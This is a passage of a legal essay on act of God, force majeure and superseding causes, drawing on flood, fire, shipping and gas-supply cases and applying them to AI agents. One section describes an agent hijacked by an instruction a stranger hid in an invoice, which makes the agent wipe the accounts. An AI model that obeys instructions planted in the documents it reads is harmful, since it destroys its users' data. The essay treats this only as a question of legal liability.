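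Short-range forecasts narrow the defence too, because they give people time to act. In *Michaels*, the Hudson flooded at Albany on 8 February 1857, and the railway's freight agent learned of it at about midnight from a watchman who had seen the water coming. The river had not been that high in at least thirty years, and the freight house stood thirteen or fourteen feet above the ordinary tides. A freight manager today would probably be warned well before the water reached the building, and would be careless to ignore the warning.

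The Hudson came up again in *Sabine Towing & Transp. Co. v. United States* (1981), a case summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. A barge operator spilled oil after high water damaged its vessel, and it asked the federal government to refund its clean-up costs. It could recover them only if an act of God was the sole cause of the spill. The court denied the claim because high water on the Hudson is regular and predictable.

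Better records can occasionally help a defendant prove that an event was far outside the normal range, but they make it much harder to mount a defence by saying only that the weather was terrible.

### When the defendant was careless too

The act of God defence generally fails if the defendant's own negligence contributed to the loss. In *Tompkins v. The Dutchess of Ulster*, a steamboat loaded in New York for Peekskill sank in a storm. The owners blamed the violent weather. The pilot testified that the boilers had leaked and put out their own fires, so the engines could not work, and that somebody had left an ash hole open below the deck. A sound boat might well have survived the storm, and the court held the vessel liable for the cargo.

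Negligence matters only if it affected the outcome, and courts have disagreed about who must prove whether it did. In *Michaels*, Judge Davies said that the carrier had to show that its own neglect had not contributed. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Company v. Reeves* (1869), a carrier that showed a flood had caused the loss did not also have to prove its own care, and the owner of the goods had to prove negligence.

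### Goods delayed and then flooded

The hardest question is what it means for negligence to contribute to the harm. Two lawsuits against the same railway company over the flood of February 1857 had opposite results.

In *Denny v. New York Central Railroad* (1859), the railroad was carrying Boston-bound wool to Albany and carelessly held it for six days at Syracuse. The wool reached the Albany depot late, and a flood submerged it there. The jury found that, without the delay, the wool would have left for Boston before the river rose. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set aside its verdict for the owner, holding that a wrongdoer is liable only for the proximate consequences of his acts and that the flood was the proximate cause here. The court relied on a Pennsylvania case in which a canal boat set out with a lame horse, fell behind, and met a flood that wrecked it. The lame horse was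 held to be too remote a cause. The wool's owner could have a new trial, but only for losses that flowed directly from the delay.

*Michaels* involved three cases of cloth and velvet bound for Rochester. The railway forwarded two promptly but kept the third at Albany because a connecting railway had not sent a bill for its charges. After about three days, the flood reached the third case there and did $100 of damage. Judge Davies held that the missing bill did not justify keeping the goods, so the delay was negligent, and that this negligence had combined with the flood to cause the damage. The railway therefore lost the defence, although its delay was only half as long as the one in *Denny*.

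Judge Wright had another reason, specific to the night of the flood. At about one in the morning the water dropped three feet, and the case of goods was still dry. Employees later laid the case on a sheet of boiler iron across two barrels, but by then it was wet. If they had done this during the lull, they would have saved it.

In *Green-Wheeler Shoe Co. v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Co* (1906), the Iowa Supreme Court called the conflict among American courts irreconcilable. On the agreed facts, the railway had negligently delayed goods on their way from Fort Dodge to Kansas City, and an extraordinary flood caught them on 30 May 1903. They would have escaped it without the delay. Many textbook writers thought the weight of authority favoured Massachusetts, but the Iowa court sided with New York.

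The judges' main argument was that, although the railway could not have foreseen this flood, any reasonable person could foresee that goods are more likely to meet some disaster the longer they spend in transit. If a journey that should take four days takes ten, the goods are in the carrier's hands for two and a half times as long. The judges rejected the answer that prompt delivery might have exposed the goods to some other danger. To rely on it, a carrier had to show that the same loss must have happened anyway. They compared the case with earlier Iowa decisions about goods that carriers had unloaded in Chicago, in breach of a promise not to change cars, shortly before the great fire burned them. Those carriers were liable even though nobody could have predicted the fire.

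The exposure argument is good but slightly too broad. Almost any careless delay increases exposure to almost any later misfortune, and avoiding floods is not why railroads run trains on time. The Massachusetts position is stronger if liability should extend only to the dangers that make conduct careless, while the New York and Iowa position is stronger if the question is whether a careless carrier or a blameless owner should bear a loss that the carelessness brought about.

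Courts continued to disagree in practice. The US Supreme Court had sided with Massachusetts in *Reeves* and excused a carrier whose negligence was only a remote cause. Illinois generally followed New York, but in *Dean v. Belt Railway Co. of Chicago* (1918), the Illinois Appellate Court applied the federal rules to tobacco shipped between states and held that a flood was the proximate cause of its loss, despite delays in transit.

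### Two fires that merge

Delay cases pass the "but for" test, since the goods would have been safe without the delay, but cases of merging fires fail it. Suppose a railway carelessly lets its engine start one fire, lightning starts another, and the two join and burn down a lumber yard. If either fire alone would have destroyed the yard, then the yard would have burned without the railway's fire, and also without the lightning.

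In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1898), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for the loss of the claimants' property. The railway's alleged negligence had started a fire about a mile and a quarter southwest of the property. A second fire, of unknown origin, came from the northwest, and the two joined before they reached the property. The court accepted that if two careless people had started the fires, each would have been liable for the whole loss. But it said that damages are meant to compensate for harm caused by negligence, not to punish negligence, and the same property would have burned at the same time without any negligence.

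That reasoning is more coherent than its critics allowed. Damages are meant to put victims where they would have been without the wrong, and these victims would have suffered the same fire damage anyway. The law needs a special rule when two people carelessly start fires, because otherwise each could point to the other and the victim would recover nothing, even though there would have been no fire if both had been careful. The weakness of *Cook* was that nobody knew how the other fire had started, and the railway escaped liability because the victims could not identify the person responsible for it.

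The same court, the Wisconsin Supreme Court, corrected this in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). A locomotive fire met a fire of unknown origin and roughly equal size 940 feet north of the claimant's property, and the combined fire destroyed the property. The court thought it "morally certain" that a human being had started the second fire, and held the railway liable for all the damage. The railway might have been excused if the second fire had a natural origin, such as lightning, or was so much larger that it engulfed the railway's fire. The railway would have had to prove either excuse, and it had not tried to.

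The Minnesota Supreme Court had already gone further in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). The railway faced a claim for property that burned on 12 October 1918, after a summer of severe drought and in winds that reached 76 miles an hour. The trial judge had told jurors to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial" factor in the damage, even if it had mingled with other fires. The Supreme Court approved that instruction. It would not adopt *Cook* if that case meant that a railway escaped liability whenever another fire would have done the same damage, however large a part the railway's own fire had played.

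The court in *Anderson* also rejected the argument that the wind and drought were acts of God. Neither could have destroyed anything without a fire, and a railway that leaves a fire burning for days in abnormally dry country should expect it to spread. This ruling is less controversial than the one on merging fires. When a natural event and negligence are both necessary for the harm, the negligent party is liable for all of it.

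### Harm caused "solely" by an act of God

Legislators can settle most of these arguments in advance through the wording of a statute. The US Superfund statute, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, makes owners of polluted sites and companies that sent waste there strictly liable for clean-up costs. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a defendant who pleads act of God must prove that the release and the damage "were caused solely by" it. The same text defines an act of God to include only an exceptional, inevitable and irresistible natural event whose effects due care or foresight could not have prevented.

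The defendant in *Nichols* would find it much harder to win under that wording. Lord Justice Mellish dismissed the claimant's argument about the water already in the lakes, but a claimant could use the word "solely" to support that kind of argument.

Defendants invoked the clause in *United States v. Stringfellow* (1987), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The federal and Californian governments had sued over a toxic waste site, and the defendants blamed its leaks on heavy rains in 1969 and 1979. Judge James Ideman held that the rains were foreseeable from the normal climate and that proper drainage channels could have prevented the harm. He also found, according to ELR's summary, that the rains were not the sole cause. Any one of these findings would have defeated the defence. The handbook chapter *Defenses and Exceptions to Liability* says that defendants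 have used it "with little success", as one would expect from the definition.

The judge also had to decide whether to divide liability among the defendants. If they had caused distinct harms, each would pay for its own. If they had caused a single harm that could not be divided, each was liable for all of it, though it could later ask the others to contribute. The defendants had to prove that the harm could be divided, and they could not, because their wastes had mixed and reacted.

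### Dividing damage between a storm and a culvert

The same approach can separate a defendant's share of the damage from nature's. Suppose a storm floods a warehouse and does £100,000 of damage. The owner of the land above had carelessly built a culvert that was too small. With a culvert of the proper size, the water would have ruined only the stock on the floor, worth £40,000. The undersized culvert raised the water to the shelves and ruined another £60,000 of stock.

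| Rule | What the culvert's owner pays |
|---|---|
| Any contributing negligence makes the owner liable for the whole loss | £100,000 |
| Causal apportionment: the owner pays only for what the negligence added | £60,000 |
| Causal apportionment, if the storm alone would have ruined all the stock | Nothing |

Causal apportionment applies the "but for" test to each part of the loss, and it seems the fairest rule when the evidence allows it. If the owner had to pay the full £100,000, the warehouse would be compensated for £40,000 of damage that it would have suffered even if its neighbour had been perfectly careful. The split is hard to prove, because somebody has to model how high the water would have risen with a proper culvert. If the culvert's owner bears the burden of proof, as the defendants did in *Stringfellow*, weak evidence will leave the owner paying the whole £100,000.

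Courts could disagree about the last row of the table. A court would award nothing if it followed *Cook* or adopted the possible exception in *Kingston* for a natural fire. A court that followed *Anderson* could award the full £100,000 if water from the culvert was a substantial part of the flood that ruined the stock. Courts are more likely to agree to award nothing if the storm had ruined all the stock before the extra water arrived.

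Causal apportionment also differs from comparative fault, which divides a loss according to how blameworthy each party was. A storm cannot be at fault, so if no one at the warehouse was at fault either, comparative fault makes the culvert's owner liable for 100 per cent of the loss.

### Bad weather and AI systems

An agent's own mistake does not meet the natural-cause element, because people built the agent, chose its permissions and put it to work. Cases that mix a natural event with negligence are more realistic. Suppose lightning cuts the power to a data centre while an agent is moving the bookkeeping customer's records from one drive to another. When the power returns, the agent mistakes the half-filled new folder for a complete copy and deletes the original, at a cost of £40,000. The lightning was natural, but power cuts are ordinary events, and engineers know how to prepare for them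 by providing backup power and making a program verify a copy before it deletes anything. The company behind the agent is therefore in much the same position as the owners of the steamboat with leaking boilers.

The act of God defence would make little difference here, because negligence is the main claim available. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have made the agent check the copy. If so, the company is liable for the whole £40,000, subject to the earlier doubts about economic loss, because the power cut alone would only have paused the job. The lightning and the missing check were both necessary for the loss, like the wind and the fire in *Anderson*.

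The company owes less if the lightning would have done some of the damage anyway. If the power surge would have destroyed records worth £12,000 whatever the agent did, causal apportionment leaves the company paying the remaining £28,000, provided that somebody can prove the division. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because it usually holds the logs and can often replay the incident with the fault corrected. If floodwater had been ruining the drive and every backup at the same moment, the company would owe nothing under *Cook* but might owe everything under *Anderson*.

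A close equivalent of the delay cases would be an agent that carelessly postpones a backup for three days before a flood destroys the only copy of the records. The company would cite *Denny* and call the delay a remote cause, but that argument should be weaker than it was for the railway. Railways hurry freight for commercial reasons, whereas people make backups because drives can fail or flood without warning, so a sudden loss is the danger that made the delay careless. Under *Michaels*, a company must also act sensibly once trouble starts. Staff who know that a storm has scrambled an agent's data and leave the agent running are in the same position as the men who did not lift the goods off the floor.

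*Nugent v Smith* could help a hosting company if a customer runs its own agent on servers rented from the company, and the agent reacts to a brief network failure by erasing the customer's files. The company resembles the shipowner carrying a nervous mare, because part of the trouble came from the customer's own property. If the shipowner had owned the mare and she had kicked somebody else's horse, her behaviour would not have been an excuse, so the comparison does not help a company that supplied the agent itself.

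Even a severe solar storm may not excuse a manufacturer, although it seems the best candidate for the traditional defence because it is rare and can disrupt satellite positioning over a large area. If one sends a self-driving tractor through a neighbour's greenhouse, the manufacturer could say that it had never seen a solar storm of that strength. But it only needed to foresee that the tractor might lose its position signal, which can also happen because of jamming, a damaged aerial or thick tree cover. A tractor that stops when it cannot reliably determine its position would be safe in all of these situations. Many natural events affect software through a few channels, such as power, networks and sensors, and engineers can test what happens when each one fails. The defence would have a real chance only if the event was so extreme that it also defeated reasonable safeguards.

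Under strict liability, the answer would depend on the wording of the statute. The German traffic rules described earlier are already severe, since a holder cannot plead an unavoidable event when the vehicle's own equipment malfunctioned, whatever the weather, though the broader excuse of force majeure has its own tests. If a new AI law excused only harm caused "solely" by an act of God, a company whose system mishandled a storm would pay for all the harm, even if the company had been careful. A legislature that thought this too harsh could write causal apportionment into the law. The company in the lightning example would then pay £28,000, and the customer would bear the £12,000 loss that the surge would have caused anyway.

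## Force majeure: excuses in contract and in civil law

Companies that deal by contract can write their own list of excuses into a force majeure clause instead of relying on a judge's definition of an act of God. The clause relieves a party of an obligation when an event beyond its control stops it from performing. The list can include things people do, such as strikes and government orders, so a clause is more likely to help an AI company than the older act of God defence. In France and other civil-law countries, force majeure is also a general rule that applies without a clause, and French courts apply it to accidents between strangers.

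A clause binds only the parties who agreed to it, so the excuses in the software company's and the developer's contracts don't bind the bookkeeping customer. The bookkeeping firm's own contract with the customer might include a force majeure clause, but the firm would struggle to rely on it because its own agent, rather than an outside event, deleted the records. Force majeure clauses mostly cover late or missing work, so they suit an agent that stops working much better than one that does damage.

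### How a clause works

Force majeure clauses differ a great deal in wording. In *Point Energy Partners Permian, LLC v. MRC Permian Company*, a 2023 Texas Supreme Court decision, Justice Devine said they differ in how they define the event, the causal link they require, the effort the party must make to overcome the problem, the notice it must give and the relief it gets. He said that courts must read each clause on its own terms.

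Mr Justice Teare (2018), in *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited*, worked through a typical force majeure clause. The oil company Tullow had hired a drilling rig for about $600,000 a day. To be excused, it had to show that an event on the contract's list, such as a government drilling moratorium, had delayed or prevented performance. The event had to be beyond Tullow's control, happen without its fault or negligence, and be something that reasonable diligence could not prevent or provide against. Both parties had to use reasonable endeavours to overcome it. If the disruption lasted 60 days in a row, Tullow could end the contract.

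Tullow also had to give notice, and Teare held that it would lose the excuse otherwise. The duty arose once delay became a realistic possibility, and a remote chance of trouble was not enough.

Suppose the software company promises to reconcile the bookkeeping firm's accounts by the last day of each month, and the force majeure clause in its contract lists "failure of a third-party computing service". The developer's model goes offline on the 30th. The listed event has happened, but the company must still show that the outage made it late, that it could not reasonably have worked round the outage, and that it told the firm in time.

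### Frustration and impracticability

A party without a force majeure clause has to rely on the general law, which in England means the doctrine of frustration. A contract is frustrated when a later event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. Frustration is hard to establish. In *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), a salvage company had chartered a small tanker for up to 20 days to help with a ship aground near Karachi. The port authority refused to let the tanker leave, and it was stuck for more than three months. The Court of Appeal held that the charter was not frustrated, partly because salvors know that authorities sometimes detain vessels after an oil spill.

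Frustration ends the contract automatically for both sides, whereas a force majeure clause can suspend it instead. A two-day model outage would not frustrate a three-year software contract. A permanent government ban on the model might, if the parties had contracted for that specific model.

American law has a similar doctrine of impossibility. For sales of goods, it also has a somewhat looser doctrine, impracticability, which covers events that both parties assumed would not happen. Judge Duncan (2024), in *Mieco, L.L.C. v. Pioneer Natural Resources USA, Incorporated*, explained how a force majeure clause can excuse more than the general law does. Pioneer, a gas producer in west Texas, had promised the trading firm MIECO 20,000 units of gas a day. Winter Storm Uri froze wells and pipelines across the region in February 2021, and for several days Pioneer delivered nothing. MIECO paid about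 $9 million extra for replacement gas.

MIECO argued that the storm had not "prevented" delivery, because Pioneer could have bought gas elsewhere. Duncan rejected the idea that "prevent" meant "make impossible". New York law, which governed the contract, already excused impossible performance, so on MIECO's reading the negotiated clause would have added nothing. Requiring diligence in overcoming an event would also have been pointless if nobody could overcome it.

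### When the excuse is only one of two causes

Tullow had planned to use its rig in the TEN group of oilfields until the autumn of 2016, and then in another area, Greater Jubilee. In April 2015 an international tribunal hearing a boundary dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire ordered Ghana to prevent new drilling in the disputed waters, which included TEN. Tullow could still complete wells it had already started, which kept the rig in use until October 2016. By then the plan for Greater Jubilee had failed too. A bearing had seized on the vessel that processed oil there, and the government was unwilling to approve the new drilling plan until the fault was dealt with.

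Tullow ended the hire and blamed the moratorium. By then similar rigs cost $150,000 to $200,000 a day, and some of Tullow's staff had been exploring a force majeure exit under the name "Project Voldemort", which Teare found unsurprising. He held that this clause excused Tullow only if a listed event was the sole effective cause. The moratorium had prevented drilling at TEN, but the missing approval, which was not a listed event, had prevented it at Greater Jubilee, so Tullow lost. Seadrill, the rig's owner, had claimed about $277 million.

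Either field would have given the rig some work, so both events helped to leave it idle, much as the wind and the railway's fire both helped to burn the property in *Anderson*. Tullow caused neither event, but it had promised to pay for the rig, so it bore every risk that the clause did not shift to Seadrill.

Contract law has no general rule for cases with two causes. Teare noted that an insurer is not liable if one cause of a loss is covered and the other is excluded, while a sea carrier is liable if its ship was unseaworthy, even if an excused peril also contributed. *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018), a summary by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, says the answer depends on how the particular clause is interpreted.

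In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), Limbungan had agreed to supply cargoes of iron ore pellets for shipment from Brazil to Malaysia. Demand from Malaysian steel mills collapsed, and Limbungan shipped nothing in the second half of 2015. On 5 November, a dam burst at the mine that supplied its usual port, which was enough by itself to make shipments from there impossible until well into the following year. The contract's clause excusing non-performance covered accidents at the mine, but Limbungan would probably have defaulted on the five disputed shipments even if the dam had not burst.

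According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's article *The relevance of the 'but for' causation test* (2026), the English Court of Appeal held that the dam burst did not excuse Limbungan. The clause covered failures "resulting from" a listed event that "directly affect" performance, so Limbungan had to show that it would have performed but for the burst. Some older clauses in the grain trade instead cancel the contract as soon as an export ban begins, so that both sides know whether it still binds them. The seller does not have to prove that it had a cargo ready.

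The shipowner recovered just under $20 million, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW, in *Classic Maritime Inc v Limbungan Makmur SDN BHD [2019] EWCA Civ 1102*. The trial judge had awarded only nominal damages, reasoning that Limbungan, the charterer, could not have shipped anything after the dam burst even if it had been willing. The Court of Appeal instead compared the shipowner's position with the one it would have been in if Limbungan had supplied the cargoes. Limbungan had promised to supply the ore, not merely to be willing to supply it, so it owed the value of that promise once its excuse failed. That holds even though the result seems harsh on Limbungan, which the burst would have excused if it had been ready to perform.

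In the Texas case, an oil company called MRC had to start a new well by 21 May 2017 or lose most of its lease. It mistakenly noted the deadline as 19 June and scheduled the well for 2 June. A well on another lease 60 miles away had partly caved in, which put the drilling rig about 30 hours behind. After discovering its mistake, MRC claimed that this delay was force majeure and had extended the deadline. Devine held that the clause did not cover a delay to work that was already scheduled for after the deadline.

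These decisions would make it risky for an AI company to blame an outage without checking its own records. If the software company had scheduled the month-end job for the 3rd by mistake, a two-day outage on the 30th would not excuse the company. If its own expired security certificate would also have stopped the job, it would lose under a clause like Limbungan's and probably under one like Tullow's. The company should therefore keep logs that show what the agent would have done if the model had been available.

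### Working round an outage

Even if the moratorium had been the only cause, Tullow would have lost because it did not try hard enough to use the rig elsewhere. It had four other places to drill, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. They were less profitable, but Tullow could not consider only its own interests. Teare reasoned that a party that could not use expense as an excuse before the event should not be able to do so afterwards. He accepted that there were limits. Completing a well that was known to be dry would be pointless, and an older case had treated a cost of a hundred times the contract price as prohibitive.

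By that standard, a software company with a £5,000 contract would have to switch to another developer's model for £6,000 and take the loss, but probably not if switching cost £500,000.

American courts were more lenient with Pioneer. Duncan had sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the storm had prevented delivery and whether Pioneer had made reasonable efforts. In October 2025, the trial court found for Pioneer on both points. Hall (2025) describes how Pioneer had insulated wells and prepared equipment before the storm. It did not have to buy replacement gas, because the industry does not expect that of a producer that has lost its supply. Bidding for scarce gas would have pushed up prices and distracted producers from repairs. The law firm Reed Smith adds that MIECO had negotiated an express duty to find replacement gas in other contracts, but not in this one.

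Most companies that sell AI agents are more like Targa, which resold gas but produced none, than like Pioneer. Targa bought mainly from its affiliates but got about 29 per cent of the gas it needed for its contract with MIECO from others. When the affiliates' plants froze, Targa cut its deliveries. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that Targa should have kept buying from its usual outside sources, to the extent reasonable, even at much higher prices. The gas industry protested. In *MIECO L.L.C. v. Targa Gas Marketing L.L.C.* (2026), the court withdrew that ruling and asked the Texas Supreme Court whether such a reseller must buy on the open market during a force majeure event and, if so, what efforts count as reasonable.

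Under the withdrawn ruling, an AI company that normally sends some of its work to a second model would have had to keep using that model during an outage, while a company that had never arranged an alternative might have been excused. A court could correct this odd result by asking whether it was reasonable to depend on one supplier, as Tullow's clause allowed by requiring diligence to "provide against" the event. That question matters more for software than for gas, because preparation can cut the time needed to change models from weeks to minutes.

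A company could also add "failure of an AI system" to its list of excuses. This might cover an outage at a supplier, but it would be unlikely to excuse a failure of the company's own badly tested agent if the clause still required the event to be beyond the company's control and not caused by its negligence. A clause without those conditions would be risky for customers, because it would excuse the company whenever its own system failed.

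### The French test

Article 1218 of the French Civil Code excuses a party to a contract when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. The excuse applies only if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it made the contract and could not have avoided its effects by appropriate measures. Lawyers traditionally say that the event must be external, unforeseeable and irresistible.

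Externality has become less important in contract. In 2006 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on the case of a man who had agreed to build a specially designed machine but fell ill with cancer and died before delivering it. The court accepted his illness as force majeure, though it was hardly external to him, because he could have neither foreseen nor resisted it.

It matters much more in accidents between strangers. The Civil Code makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping. In *Jand'heur* (1930), a case about a lorry that overturned and injured a girl, the Cour de cassation held that a keeper cannot escape liability by proving that he was not at fault or that the cause of the accident is unknown. He has to prove that the accident had an outside cause. The owners of the *Olympia* would have lost under this rule, because the steering rope, with its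 hidden flaw, was part of the thing in their keeping. The German rule on vehicle failures rests on similar reasoning.

With AI, it is hard to decide who the keeper is. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Cour de cassation distinguished control over how a thing is used from control over its internal structure, which a manufacturer may retain after handing the thing over. By analogy, a French judge might treat the developer as keeper of the model's internal workings and the user as keeper of its use. The developer would be liable for a deletion caused by the model itself, and the user for one caused by a reckless assignment, though many incidents would involve both. It is also unsettled whether a program without a physical body counts as a "thing".

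In France, the 1985 Loi Badinter bars the driver or keeper of a motor vehicle from pleading force majeure or the act of a third party against the victim of a road accident. A pedestrian can lose compensation for injuries only in narrow cases, such as an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Motor insurance was already compulsory, so in practice legislators had to decide whether policyholders, through their premiums, or injured people should pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented. If black ice sends a self-driving car into a pedestrian, the insurer has to pay, and nobody needs to work out whether the software should have been able to prevent the collision.

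### What airlines cannot blame

A 2004 EU regulation entitles passengers to fixed compensation for cancelled flights unless the airline proves "extraordinary circumstances", so the EU's Court of Justice has often had to distinguish inside causes from outside ones. In *Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), the airline cancelled a flight from Vienna after finding a complex engine defect the day before. The court held that an event is extraordinary only if it is not inherent in the normal running of an airline and is beyond the airline's actual control. Technical problems generally fail that test, since airlines deal with them all the time. The airline must also show that it took all reasonable measures, and meeting the minimum maintenance rules is not enough to prove this.

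In *van der Lans v KLM* (2015), the court applied this to parts that had failed unexpectedly and before the end of their normal life, and held that the failures did not excuse the airline. In *Pešková v Travel Service* (2017), it held that a bird strike was extraordinary because the cause lay outside the aircraft. It also ruled that when a delay has several causes, the time due to an unavoidable extraordinary event is subtracted. If a flight arrives four hours late and an unavoidable bird strike accounts for 90 minutes, the delay counts as two and a half hours, which is below the three-hour threshold for compensation.

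An agent's ordinary mistakes resemble failed aircraft parts. A company that runs agents all day will see them misread instructions, and it cannot call a mistake extraordinary just because it did not predict that particular one. *Wallentin-Hermann* allowed an exception for a hidden manufacturing defect that the maker reveals in aircraft already in service, and in 2024 the court excused Finnair for a fault in a new type of aircraft after the maker acknowledged a hidden design defect affecting all of them. A deployer could make the same argument if a developer announced that every copy of its model had a dangerous flaw, but the developer could not, because those rulings protected the airline and not the manufacturer.

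An outage may or may not count as an excuse. In 2019 the German Federal Court of Justice treated a telecommunications failure that took down check-in computers at a New York terminal as extraordinary, since the airport operator was responsible for the installation. A software company has a weaker case when its model supplier goes offline, because it chose that supplier and could have chosen another. Its case is stronger if a whole region loses its internet connection.

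### An agent that places an unexpected order

Suppose the bookkeeping firm tells its agent to buy 50 reams of paper and the agent orders 5,000. Force majeure does not excuse the firm, because nothing prevents it from paying. The firm has to argue that it never made a binding contract, or that a mistake entitles it to get out of the contract.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine's staff, the exchange's software stopped receiving outside market prices. The software then forced some customers to buy the cryptocurrency ether to cover their debts, and B2C2's program was one of the only sellers left. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, for times when the market data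 was thin. The trades went through, and Quoine reversed them the next day.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party if the other knew about its mistake. No human knew of these trades when they happened. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge, because a program of this sort does only what its programmer told it to do. The programmer had not expected anyone to accept the fallback price by mistake, and had not set it to exploit such a mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, so a programmer who learned of the problem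 later and left the program running could not rely on having been unaware of it earlier. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. That question suits modern agents better, because nobody at an AI developer has any belief about what the bookkeeping firm's agent will pay for paper. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so it made some sense to consider the programmer's state of mind. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the harder case of non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement.

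UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, has adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that comes closer to Mance's approach. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and the UN Information Service (2024) describes it as extending to AI and to deals between machines. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed or, if they agreed none, to the person using the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other side cannot rely on an action if the party to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this.

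If the paper merchant regularly sells 5,000 reams to offices and has no reason to doubt the order, the firm must pay for it, even though the agent's behaviour surprised everyone at the firm. If the agent agrees to pay £900 for a £4 ream, the merchant ought to realise something is wrong and cannot hold the firm to the price. The firm would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this, which would be difficult if the agent had overpaid the week before.

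A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but businesses can put similar terms in their contracts now. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of such terms, written for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them when the draft appeared in May. Parties might also agree on something simpler, such as requiring a person to confirm any order above a spending limit.

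### An agent hijacked by a stranger

A stranger might hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent wipe the accounts it was meant to reconcile. This is a better candidate for force majeure than an agent's own mistake, because somebody outside the company caused it deliberately. If the contract lists cyberattacks, the attack counts as a listed event. The company must still show that it was not negligent and could not reasonably have guarded against the attack. Developers have known about hidden instructions for years, so a company that let the agent delete accounts based on an unchecked invoice would probably fail to show this. It would have a stronger case if the attacker had used an unknown flaw to get past sensible limits.

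European airline law is much the same. In *Wallentin-Hermann*, the court gave sabotage as an example of an event that could be extraordinary, but the airline is excused only if it also took all reasonable measures.

Under French law, a court must first decide whether the company was still the keeper of the agent. In *Franck* (1941), a thief stole a doctor's car and killed a postman with it, and the Cour de cassation held that the doctor was no longer the keeper because he had lost the use, direction and control of the car. Someone who steals the login for an agent and runs it for his own purposes is in much the same position as the thief. But if someone plants a sentence in an invoice that the agent reads, the company remains the keeper, because the agent is still working for the company and the company can still switch it off. To be excused, the company would then have to prove that the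 attack was external, unforeseeable and irresistible.

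## Intervening causes, and whether a machine's act can be one

Force majeure is not a defense to negligence, so a company whose agent was hijacked by a stranger would instead argue that the stranger, not its own lax permissions, was responsible for the wiped accounts. The stranger's act is an intervening cause because it came after the company's conduct and helped produce the harm. If it also relieves the company of liability, it is a superseding cause. English lawyers usually say that such an act breaks the chain of causation.

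Most accidents have intervening causes, and most of those causes do not relieve anyone of liability. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, gives the example of a contractor who lays a weak foundation. An earthquake shakes the building, and a loose brick kills a pedestrian. The contractor is still liable if a court thinks he should have foreseen the earthquake. An intervening cause that does relieve a defendant of liability is called "superseding", a term Karnow describes as "wholly conclusory". Judges use it to announce that a defendant is not liable, but they need another test to decide whether he is.

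An AI company might blame the harm on another person or on the agent itself. Courts have far more experience with the first argument.

### Blaming another person

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway carelessly let a tank car derail, and gasoline ran into a street. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. The man said he had been lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he meant to start a fire. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that the railway was liable if he had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously. According to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, Texas Law Review, 2017), courts for a time tended to treat every deliberate wrong as a superseding cause. One defence of that rule is that it steers victims towards the most obviously guilty person. But it made Watson's compensation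 depend on a stranger's state of mind, although the gasoline was equally dangerous either way.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which American courts often follow. Section 442 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) softened the old rule by listing six considerations:

- whether the intervening force caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's negligence would otherwise have caused
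- whether the force or its consequences look extraordinary in hindsight
- whether it operated independently of the situation the defendant created, or was a normal result of it
- whether it came from a third person's act or failure to act
- whether that act was a wrong for which the third person is liable to the victim
- how blameworthy the wrong was

Suppose the software company in the earlier example of the booby-trapped invoice let its agent follow instructions in any document it opened. The customer would argue that the agent could easily have wiped the accounts by accident, so the attack caused no new kind of harm, and that such attacks are no longer extraordinary. The company would argue that a criminal acted independently and on purpose. Section 442 assigns no weights to these factors, so a judge could rule for either side.

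Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) replaces the list with a single test. When a natural force or an independent act also caused the harm, the defendant is liable only for "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Under this test the customer has a much stronger case, because letting an agent obey any document is careless largely because somebody might plant an instruction in one. The test still protects defendants from remote consequences. If the agent's careless arithmetic sends the office staff to the bank to sort out a payment, and a thief robs the empty office, the error is a factual cause of the theft. The defendant is not liable for the theft, however, because theft is not one of the risks that make it careless to leave the agent's arithmetic unchecked.

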